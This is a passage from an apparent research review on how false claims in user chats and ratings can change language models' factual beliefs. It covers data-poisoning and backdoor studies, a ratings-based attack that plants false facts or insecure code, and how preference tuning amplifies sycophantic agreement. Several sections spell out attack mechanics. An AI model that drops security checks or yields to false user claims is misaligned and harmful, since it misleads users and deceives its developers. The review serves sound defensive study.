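None of these cases is a documented example of belief erosion. More recent assistants have also gone wrong after training on users' ratings, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, but the problem there was excessive agreement with users. No developer of the systems described here published a comparison of how its system answered the same neutrally worded factual questions before and after training on what users had supplied.

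The spam attacks are the closest parallel to false claims in chat data, because a spam label can be true or false and an offensive joke can't. But a filter like SpamBayes learns about spam only from the labelled messages it receives, whereas a large language model is trained on a great many documents that mention Canberra before it is trained on any chats. Users' false claims would have to outweigh that earlier training, so a model's answer about a well-documented capital is probably harder to change than a filter's classification of a new kind of email. An obscure fact that appeared only a few times in pretraining might be much easier to change.

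The safeguards used in these earlier systems carry over less well to false claims in chat data. BlenderBot's classifier looked for toxic language, and the message "No, it's Sydney" contains none. Spam filters can look for accounts that vote together, or limit each account's influence, because an attacker usually has to cast many votes. People who sincerely believe that Sydney is Australia's capital don't coordinate, and each may mention it only once, politely, in a conversation that is otherwise good training data.

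## How much repetition of a false claim changes what a model believes?

The simplest way for a false claim to change a model's weights is to appear in the text the model learns to predict. Loss masking can keep users' messages out of that text, but not an assistant's reply that repeats their mistake. Researchers have studied this mainly with invented documents and short statements rather than real chats. They found that a thousand statements can be enough to change a model's answer about a country's capital. It usually takes more than that to change how the model uses the fact elsewhere.

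### Mixing true and false text

Churina and colleagues trained four existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to predict new text. Developers use this process, called *continual pretraining*, to update models. The new text covered 52 questions with well-established answers. For each question, the researchers chose a plausible false answer, such as tiger instead of cheetah for the fastest animal. They wrote both answers into passages that imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other genres, and varied the share of passages that gave the false answer.

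| False share of the new text | Models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Roughly a quarter to a third of the models' answers matched neither the true claim nor the false one, and this changed little as the share of false text rose. So the false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones rather than making the models vaguer. The largest model gave false answers most often.

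When half the text was false, the true answer had at most a modest lead. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports an even smaller gap for models fine-tuned on two conflicting answers to the same questions. In GPT-2 XL, the two answers had average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the gap was about as small in three other models. Without a conflict, the first answer had a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

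A model's preference tended to stay stable for a long stretch of training and then flip suddenly to the false answer. A new version could therefore pass a test of its top answers and still be close to failing it. When all the new text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues also looked for where in the network the answer changed. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any one of them. In models trained on text that was at least half false, the true answer lost its lead mainly in layers 25 to 36. Copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into a poisoned one, a layer at a time, restored up to 56.8% of the lost answers. This suggests that the damage is concentrated in the later layers. It doesn't show that the poisoned model had kept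 the fact, because the copied state came from a model that still had it.

The models also gave the false answers when questions were worded differently. A model that had learned to call a hockey puck a ball did so when answering direct questions and true-or-false questions, though it often garbled its answer when asked for a strict format. Early in training, models could also justify their new answers, for example by explaining that helium has four protons (it has two). Later the false answers remained but the explanations broke down into repetition, which suggests that so much training on so few subjects was damaging the models in other ways. Training also made correct answers rarer when the researchers asked the questions in Russian, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the false one.

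The effects on other tasks were mixed. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, tests of truthfulness and alignment mostly showed no significant change, and the largest model improved at formal logic. Training on unpoisoned text reduced the common-sense score only slightly, so Churina and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the false content. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a similar comparison in which false content accounted for little of the loss in one model. That 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.39 percentage points on a broad knowledge test after training on false capitals, only 0.31 points more than after training on true ones.

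Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. One might expect the opposite, because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their pretraining text. The false claims differed across the 52 questions, and those that contradicted common facts may have been easier to learn. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's belief about Canberra is hard to change just because many documents mention the city.

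The new text in this experiment covered only the 52 questions, whereas a company's chat data would cover millions of subjects. The closest equivalent to the false share in chat data would be, for example, the proportion of statements about Australia's capital that say it is Sydney.

### Documents written to implant a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tried to change what a model believed because they thought this could be useful for AI safety. They wrote a detailed description of a world where a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model then wrote 40,000 varied documents from that world, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on the mixture.

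The model usually came to believe the false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, many passes over a smaller set could work as well as one pass over the full 40,000. For one implausible claim, repeating only 2,000 different documents for the same total amount of training lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

A model might learn to recite a claim without using it, so the researchers also gave the trained model tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally used the false facts in these tasks. It also kept to most of them after reasoning at length, and its answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean were consistent with them, although all the documents were in English. The variety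 of the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but a large effect on its answers to indirect ones.

The outcome depended on how plausible the claim already was to the original model. Across 24 false facts, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for close to 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Sydney is presumably a fairly plausible answer for Australia's capital to a model trained on text in which many people make that mistake. Larger models were no more resistant, and on some tests they adopted the false claims more strongly.

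Bare statements have a shallower effect. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each targeted country. The models then favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. The researchers also tested each model with a guessing game, in which a program asked seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities and used the answers to pick one of eight cards. The answers led to the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

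In this respect, "No, it's Sydney" is closer to one of Tian and Rizoiu's sentences than to a bakery manual. But people also plan trips and write school essays and quizzes with an assistant, and if it accepts their mistake, the chats will contain the claim that Sydney is the capital in many different settings. That variety made the implanted claims spread in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real misinformation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers mixed 100 passages from the posts into a larger training text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the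 fires, mostly with prompts that didn't mention arson. After this training, 15 of 36 answers reported arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183. Others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people. A developer who checked only for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

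### When the text says that the claim is false

A chat log often contains the model's rebuttal next to the user's false claim, so it matters whether a model can learn from the rebuttal and disregard the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested something similar by adding a warning to the top of every synthetic document, saying the document was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. The original model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked to judge them, but it learned from them anyway.

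The apparent reliability of the source made little difference either. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones had no clear effect, and neither did removing them altogether. This suggests that a model may not discount a claim much just because it comes from an anonymous user.

They did find one way to prevent the model from learning a false story. They trained it on chats in which its instructions said that the story was false and told it to pretend otherwise. When they removed those instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instructions were less effective in documents that were not chats.

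*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) argues for training models on false claims, provided that developers label each one as false and pair it with a correction. It recommends that these examples make up 5–10% of fine-tuning tokens. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' results, because their warnings preceded hundreds of words of detailed falsehood, whereas a paired correction also gives the model the right answer to learn.

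A chat in which the assistant says that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, looks more like the paired correction, at least if the developer trains only on the assistant's reply. Training on the whole transcript would include one false statement and one true one, which makes Churina and colleagues' results for an even split more worrying. However, none of these experiments tested a user's false claim followed by an assistant's rebuttal.

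Slocum and colleagues also trained on chats in which the assistant asserted the false fact. Training on both sides of the conversation instilled the false belief as effectively as training on documents. Masking the user's messages weakened the effect, even though the assistant's replies stated the falsehood in full.

### The number of false examples and their share

Mixing a few thousand chats about Sydney into billions of other texts may not make them harmless. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid documents in the training text that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest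 had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same was true in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 250 chats could move Australia's capital. The trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no other text taught the model what should come after it. A model that has read about Australia has seen a great many sentences that name Canberra. As a rough illustration, suppose a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text:

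probability of the false answer = false statements ÷ (false statements + true statements)

If 250 documents contain the trigger and all of them continue with gibberish, gibberish follows the trigger in 100% of cases. If 250 documents say Australia's capital is Sydney and 100,000 say it is Canberra, about 0.25% of them say Sydney. These percentages depend on how many other statements there are on the same point, not on the amount of unrelated text, so obscure facts are the most vulnerable to false claims.

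Real models depart from this formula, partly because later training can count for much more than its volume suggests. Slocum and colleagues needed at most about 10,000 documents to override what a large model had learned about baking cakes from its entire pretraining text. Chats are also usually added late in training, so the earlier text naming Canberra may protect that answer less than the formula implies.

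It also matters whether the mistakes agree. Users who all name Sydney as Australia's capital are a bigger problem than users who each name a different wrong city. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the larger models, the share of correct answers was about 5 percentage points higher than the frequencies alone would predict. When the errors followed a pattern that the models could learn, the share fell to about 7 points below that prediction, although the correct answer was still more likely than the particular wrong one in the text.

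Fewer repetitions of a false claim can still do harm that a direct test misses. When Tian and Rizoiu used 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, their smallest model still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases on the direct test. But in those 15 cases, the true capital's average lead had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token, which is belief erosion in the sense used here. The facts the model got right on the direct test also accounted for 26 of the 63 times false training changed a correct choice in the guessing game to the false capital.

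### Training a model to state what it does not believe

A model may learn to give a false answer while its weights still favour the true one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that learning to do this can affect the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Earlier researchers had shown that fine-tuning on harmful material in one field, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers in others, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether harmless falsehoods could have the same effect.

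Researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. One mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated test questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the trained model was.

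A second experiment changed one recent news fact at a time. In one set of training examples, the model simply asserted the false version. In the other, its answers described a world in which the false version was true and had consequences. Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but the second led it to believe the claim more deeply and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the simple assertions, misalignment correlated closely with how much they still believed the truth (0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding one exceptional fact).

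So a false claim can be damaging even if the model never comes to believe it. Suppose thousands of training chats end with the assistant conceding that Australia's capital is Sydney, while the model's weights still favour Canberra. The developer would have trained the model to say something it does not believe. But Sydney is a mild error, and the user's insistence in these chats is an obvious explanation for the answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instructions to lie before training, so their examples contained no such explanation, only a plain question and a false reply. They also tested only one kind of fine-tuning.

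Ordinary safety filters would probably miss such data. A widely used safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model asked to look for harm flagged at most 1.2%. The two tools flagged 76–99% of each dataset with overtly dangerous medical or financial advice.

### Beliefs that the text never states

All these experiments used explicit statements of the false claim. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ten models trained on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions took the point of view of someone with one belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or lovable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

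The researchers then used a clinician-written questionnaire about 96 everyday situations. On kinds of questions the training had not covered, the models chose answers expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. On factual questions they could answer, models that had learned from someone who felt incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models that had learned from someone who felt capable.

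These beliefs were about the model itself, so the study does not show that a model could learn a false capital from hints. But it suggests another way chats could make a model less useful on facts it knows. If assistants in the training data keep apologising to users who wrongly correct them, the next version might learn that it is often mistaken. It could then decline to name Australia's capital even though it still favours Canberra over Sydney. However, no model in the study was trained on apologies, and the effect may depend on the emotional content of the reactions.

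Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a person called Sam instead of the model's own replies. In three models this reduced the shift only moderately, for example from 22.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Labeling a message as the user's may therefore protect the model only partly if the developer trains on the message itself.

### How long a learned claim lasts

If a company updates its model often, later training may gradually erase what the model learned from earlier updates. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts one after another, including one about a metal that melts when it gets cold. After learning the last fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 when each fact had been taught by repeating the same statement,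 compared with 46% when each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

How well the model retained the original fact depended on how it was taught later facts. After learning ten later facts from repeated statements, it answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact, regardless of how it had first learned that fact. When the later facts came in varied examples, it answered 44–48%. This suggests that both false claims and true corrections from one week's chats could fade over the following weeks.

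The model often retained some trace of a fact it seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. In these cases, the statement of the fact had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained in training.

False claims do not always fade with further training. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on text that didn't mention the affected countries, and the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger phrase, then continued training it on clean text, and the behaviour slowly weakened. All three studies used different types of later training, so they don't provide a general estimate of how long a claim about Sydney would last.

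Training on the true capitals worked better, at least on direct questions. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false statements replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but they scored only 10.8% in the guessing game, which is no better than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same extra training. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is more like what happens in chat data, the corrected models scored 82.7%.

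## Can thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings plant a false fact?

Hilel and colleagues' *LLM Hypnosis* is direct evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change what a model knows, though the evidence is more informative about invented facts than about well-known ones. Many researchers have held that such training changes only how a model talks. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked a reply, so it seems an unlikely way to teach a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

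### The view that preference tuning changes only style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. A thousand examples could hardly have taught the model everything it needed to know to give those answers, so most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

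Exam scores seemed to support the same view. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback and 74.0% after it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

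Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave each model pairs of true and false statements, with one false statement placing Seattle in France. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one statement to the other to see which parts changed whether the model judged a statement true. The locations of these parts were almost the same before and after post-training. Copying internal states from the original model into the post-trained one also changed its judgments, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added new representations of knowledge.

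None of this rules out a change to a particular fact. The GPT-4 average includes a fall from 91.4% to 86.2% on one mathematics exam and a rise from 57.5% to 67.5% on another. Du and colleagues showed where models store facts, and a model could store a different answer in the same place. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, because suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's supporters never defined "knowledge" precisely.

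A large model's training data probably contains many statements that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and far more that Canberra is. Preference tuning could switch the model's answer to Sydney without teaching it anything new, just by making that familiar answer more likely than Canberra. The next person to ask would then get the wrong capital, even if the change is arguably superficial.

### An attack that needs only prompts and ratings

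Hilel and colleagues asked what a single user could do by writing prompts and rating replies, with no access to the training data or the weights. The user cannot write the replies, so a rating can promote a false claim only if the model sometimes makes that claim.

The attacker gets around this by writing a false reply and a harmless one in the prompt and asking the model to pick one at random. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model picks the false reply or a thumbs-down if it picks the harmless one. If the company later uses these ratings for preference tuning, the model becomes more likely to give the false reply to that prompt. The attack succeeds only if the model also becomes more likely to repeat the false claim when other people ask a plain question. In a second version, the attacker includes that plain question in the prompt to link the claim to it.

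Models went along with the random choice. GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters gave it more often, Qwen2.5 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B 68%. Hilel and colleagues ran their training experiments on Zephyr-7B, not GPT-5, and used ratings that a program had assembled rather than ratings from a live feedback button.

### How a rating changes the model's probabilities

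Most of the experiments used *KTO*, a training method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. It needs only a verdict of good or bad on a single reply, which is what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides. For a reply y to a prompt x, it starts from

r = log [ p_new(y | x) ÷ p_old(y | x) ]

where p_old is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the reply, and p_new is the probability from the model in training. The loss for one rated reply is

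thumbs-up: λ_up × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

thumbs-down: λ_down × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here r measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z is the average of r over the replies the new model tends to give, so r − z compares this reply's gain with the typical gain. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so further changes in r count for less once r is far from z. The setting β controls how soon this happens, and the two λs set how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings get. Training reduces the loss by raising r for replies people liked and lowering it for those they disliked.

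The strength of the push from one rating is proportional to

λ × β × σ(β(r − z)) × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

multiplied by how sensitive the reply's log-probability is to the weights. At the start of training, r and z are both zero and the product of the two σ terms is at its maximum of one quarter. A thumbs-up for "Sydney" therefore gets full weight at first, however unlikely the original model found that answer.

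A simplified case with only two possible replies shows why the attacker wants the model to waver. Let p be the probability of the false reply. The attacker gets to reward it on a share p of attempts, and each thumbs-up moves the balance between the replies by an amount proportional to 1 − p, since a reply that is already likely has little room to gain. On the other attempts, a thumbs-down on the harmless reply moves the balance the same way by an amount proportional to p. The average push per attempt is

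p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half, so GPT-5's 43% is close to ideal for an attacker. It is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01, and zero if the model always or never gives the false reply.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for reinforcement learning, where the model generates replies and a reward function scores them, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The expected training signal for a prompt cannot exceed a multiple of the ⅔ power of the rewards' standard deviation. If nearly all the replies earn the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that prompt, even when the reward is poor. The theorem doesn't cover KTO on stored ratings, but it suggests that reinforcement learning would teach very little to a model that answers "Canberra" every time.

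### What the attack achieved

In the main experiment, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, a tenth of which were poisoned to teach it that an invented animal exists. They tested the model with plain questions that offered two options, only one of which described the animal as real.

| What the attacker controls | False option chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | about 5% |
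| Prompts and ratings | 51% |
| Prompts and ratings, with the plain question added to the prompt | 65% |
| The training examples themselves | 97% |

An attacker with full control can attach a thumbs-up to a false answer to the plain question. An attacker who controls only prompts and ratings has to rely on the claim carrying over from one context to another, and this weaker attack had roughly half to two-thirds of the effect.

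Hilel and colleagues also tried false financial headlines, such as one announcing a sudden fall in the stock market. In the 2025 version of the paper, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 32%, after 1,000 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The revised version gives a starting rate of 34% and describes the 73% result as one poisoned rating to every 100 ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings. Both versions support the conclusion that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data.

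In the revised paper, presented at a 2026 conference, Hilel and colleagues report that the attack also works with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that learns from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. They describe the effects as comparable with KTO's, but the DPO figures are much smaller, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The attack may therefore depend on the training method more than they suggest.

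### How much these numbers prove

A score of 51% on a two-option question is about chance. The model had rejected the invented animal about 95% of the time, so the first version of the attack changed its answers substantially but did not make it reliably accept the animal as real.

In the revised paper, the researchers also asked open-ended questions and had another model judge the answers, which mostly did not contain the false facts. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to what it would have said anyway. It took 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, to get the false claim into 16% of answers. The researchers' 2026 poster gives lower figures for large amounts of training data, 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the news.

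Two-option tests can also understate the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, some models wrote the false capital in their answers even though they scored the true one higher in a direct comparison. A developer would need to test both written answers and direct comparisons.

Insecure code was much easier to plant. After training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, Zephyr-7B left out a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hilel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new concept that contradicts its existing knowledge. The false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital falls between these two cases. It already appears in the model's training data, which should help the attacker, but so does a great deal of evidence for Canberra.

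The experiments tested false news headlines, not facts as well documented as a country's capital. A model cannot know from old training text whether the stock market fell last week, and Zephyr-7B chose the false headlines about a third of the time before any attack. Some of the harmless replies did not contradict the false ones. For example, one false reply announced an emergency rise in interest rates, while its harmless counterpart described how the Federal Reserve manages the economy. Raising the probability of a false headline falls short of weakening a belief the model held firmly.

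The ordinary ratings also made the attack easier. They apparently came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of judgements by an AI model, and dealt with other subjects. None of them was a thumbs-up for the true answer to the disputed question. Hilel and colleagues think dilution failed because the poisoned ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while the others pushed it in unrelated directions. In a real product, other people would ask about Australia's capital and some would approve of "Canberra". A hundred ratings of that answer would do more to counter the attack than ten thousand ratings of unrelated replies.

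A theoretical result also suggests that a fixed number of ratings may not be enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a stored dataset must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. But the proof probably concerns the broader goal of steering a model's behaviour in general, where the attacker competes with all the other ratings.

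### Why general benchmarks miss a planted fact

Throughout the invented-animal attack, Zephyr-7B scored about 60% on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. In the news experiment its score rose by about 2%, so a company that relied only on this test would have seen nothing wrong in either case.

The full MMLU has 14,042 questions. If a planted fact changes the answer to one of them, the score falls by 0.007 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation between training runs. More likely, no question mentions the fact.

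Averages can hide bigger losses too. Tian and Rizoiu compared a model trained on false capitals with a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The first scored almost half a point higher overall but 16 points lower on the section called Global Facts. The two models had different kinds of training, so the false statements may not have caused that gap.

The older evidence that preference tuning does not change a model's knowledge has the same weakness. GPT-4's average exam scores were nearly identical before and after training on feedback, which shows that the training did not damage its knowledge as a whole, but individual facts could still have changed. To find a planted falsehood, a developer has to test the model on the claims that users are disputing.

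### When the raters are sincere but wrong

An attacker picks one claim, repeats it, and gets the model to give the true answer sometimes and the false one at other times. People who honestly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital do none of this. They rate whatever the assistant says, and if it says "Sydney" to only 3% of people who ask neutrally, they rarely get to reward that answer. In the two-reply case above, the average push would then be about a ninth of its maximum.

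They also have opponents. Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed what happens when people disagree about which of two replies is better. KTO, with its default equal weights, moves the model towards the reply that the majority prefers. For DPO, their proof gives the odds at which training would eventually settle:

new odds of Sydney = old odds of Sydney × [s ÷ (1 − s)]^(1/β)

where s is the share of comparisons that favour Sydney. Suppose the old model preferred Canberra by 30 to 1 and β is 0.1, a common setting. If 40% of comparisons favour Sydney, Canberra's lead grows to about 1,700 to 1. At 55%, Canberra still leads by 4 to 1, because the original model's strong preference outweighs a narrow majority. At 60%, Sydney leads by nearly 2 to 1. Actual training usually stops well before this point, and ratings of other questions affect the same weights, so these figures show the direction better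 than the size of the change.

Hilel and colleagues' set-up was very favourable to the attacker. Nobody defended the true answer, so s was 100%, and at that value the formula sets no limit on how far the odds can move.

The effect of ratings depends on what most raters believe, which may differ from what most users believe. Someone who asks for Australia's capital, expects "Canberra" and gets it has little reason to rate the answer, while someone who thinks the answer is wrong may well press thumbs-down. A common misconception could therefore get better ratings than the truth even if most users know better, and people's tendency to like replies that agree with them would add to the problem.

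Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO offers some protection against mistaken ratings because it gives little weight to a reply whose probability has moved very far from its probability under the original model. But a mistaken thumbs-up for "Sydney" has full weight at the start of training and loses influence only if other ratings make "Sydney" less likely. The protection therefore helps most when knowledgeable users are also rating the answer.

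Research on faulty ratings tends to divide them into attacks and random errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), for example, treats annotators' mistakes as random noise. A shared misconception fits neither category, because it is unplanned but can push a model as consistently as an attack does.

Sincere users can accidentally recreate the condition most useful to the attack. When a user says they are fairly sure that Australia's capital is Sydney, an assistant may correct them in some chats and agree in others. Like the attacker's prompt, the user's claim sometimes leads the assistant to give the false answer, and a thumbs-up then rewards that answer. However, the model may learn only to agree with users. Hilel and colleagues showed that rewarding a claim when the prompt contains it can lead the model to repeat the claim when asked a plain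 question, but they did not test prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief.

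## Why do ordinary users' ratings reward agreement with false claims?

Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has reason to like a reply that agrees, because it looks correct to them and spares them an argument. Raters who know better may still prefer that reply because it seems kinder to the person asking. Preference tuning can turn a mild preference like this into a strong habit of agreeing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference tuning that uses a reward model.

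### How choices between replies become a reward

In the usual form of RLHF, raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The standard assumption is

probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is the function in the KTO loss that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose a user has said that Sydney is the capital. If 73% of raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that says Canberra, the agreeing reply earns one more unit of reward. If raters split evenly, the two replies earn the same.

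A real prompt has many possible agreeing and correcting replies, so Shapira and colleagues pair agreeing replies with correcting ones, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply into log-odds, and average over the pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences perfectly, a positive average means that it gives agreeing replies a higher mean reward. Otherwise, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

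The bias towards agreement depends on what the user has said, so balanced data may not remove it. Raters could favour "Sydney" when one user suggests Sydney and "Melbourne" when another suggests Melbourne, and a reward model trained on both ratings would learn to reward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person holds any mistaken belief expressed in the prompt and an independent rater may not. They did not test this, but it matters for deployment data, where the person rating a reply is normally the one who asked the question.

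### How training amplifies a small preference

The developer next trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × e^(k × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

Here k is the strength of optimisation, which corresponds to 1/β in the DPO formula. Z is the average of e^(k × r) over the old model's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. From this, Shapira and colleagues prove that

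change in the rate of agreement = covariance(agreement, e^(k × r)) ÷ Z

where the covariance is also over the old model's replies. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(k × r) than correcting ones. Agreement with a false claim therefore becomes more common exactly when the reward favours it in this sense, and whether the claim is true makes no difference except through the reward.

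If every reply that agrees with the user about Sydney earns one more unit of reward than every reply that corrects the user, training at a strength of 1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or about 2.7. At a strength of 5, it multiplies them by about 148.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After, at strength 1 | After, at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 89% |
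| 30% | 54% | 98% |

The first row shows how a firm belief protects a model. When each reply either agrees or corrects, the theorem becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) ÷ Z

where p is the old chance of agreeing, and the two m terms are the average values of e^(k × r) among agreeing and correcting replies. As in the rating attack, p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never gives the false reply. The right-hand column shows that this protection weakens under stronger optimisation.

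The protection works only if the model holds its belief firmly when a user contradicts it. A model that always answers Canberra to a neutral question may still be likely to agree with a user who has said Sydney. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users merely stated an opinion. Averages for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%, and the user's claim to be a beginner or an expert made little difference.

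Stronger optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change. In a hypothetical case, 90% of the agreeing replies are plausible, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd, and raters prefer the correction 99% of the time. The absurd replies' very low rewards bring the mean reward for agreeing below the mean for correcting, so very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. But at a strength of 1, a 30% chance of agreeing rises to about 37%, because training has nearly eliminated the absurd replies and made the plausible ones more common.

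### What raters and reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They took questions from public tests and added either a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

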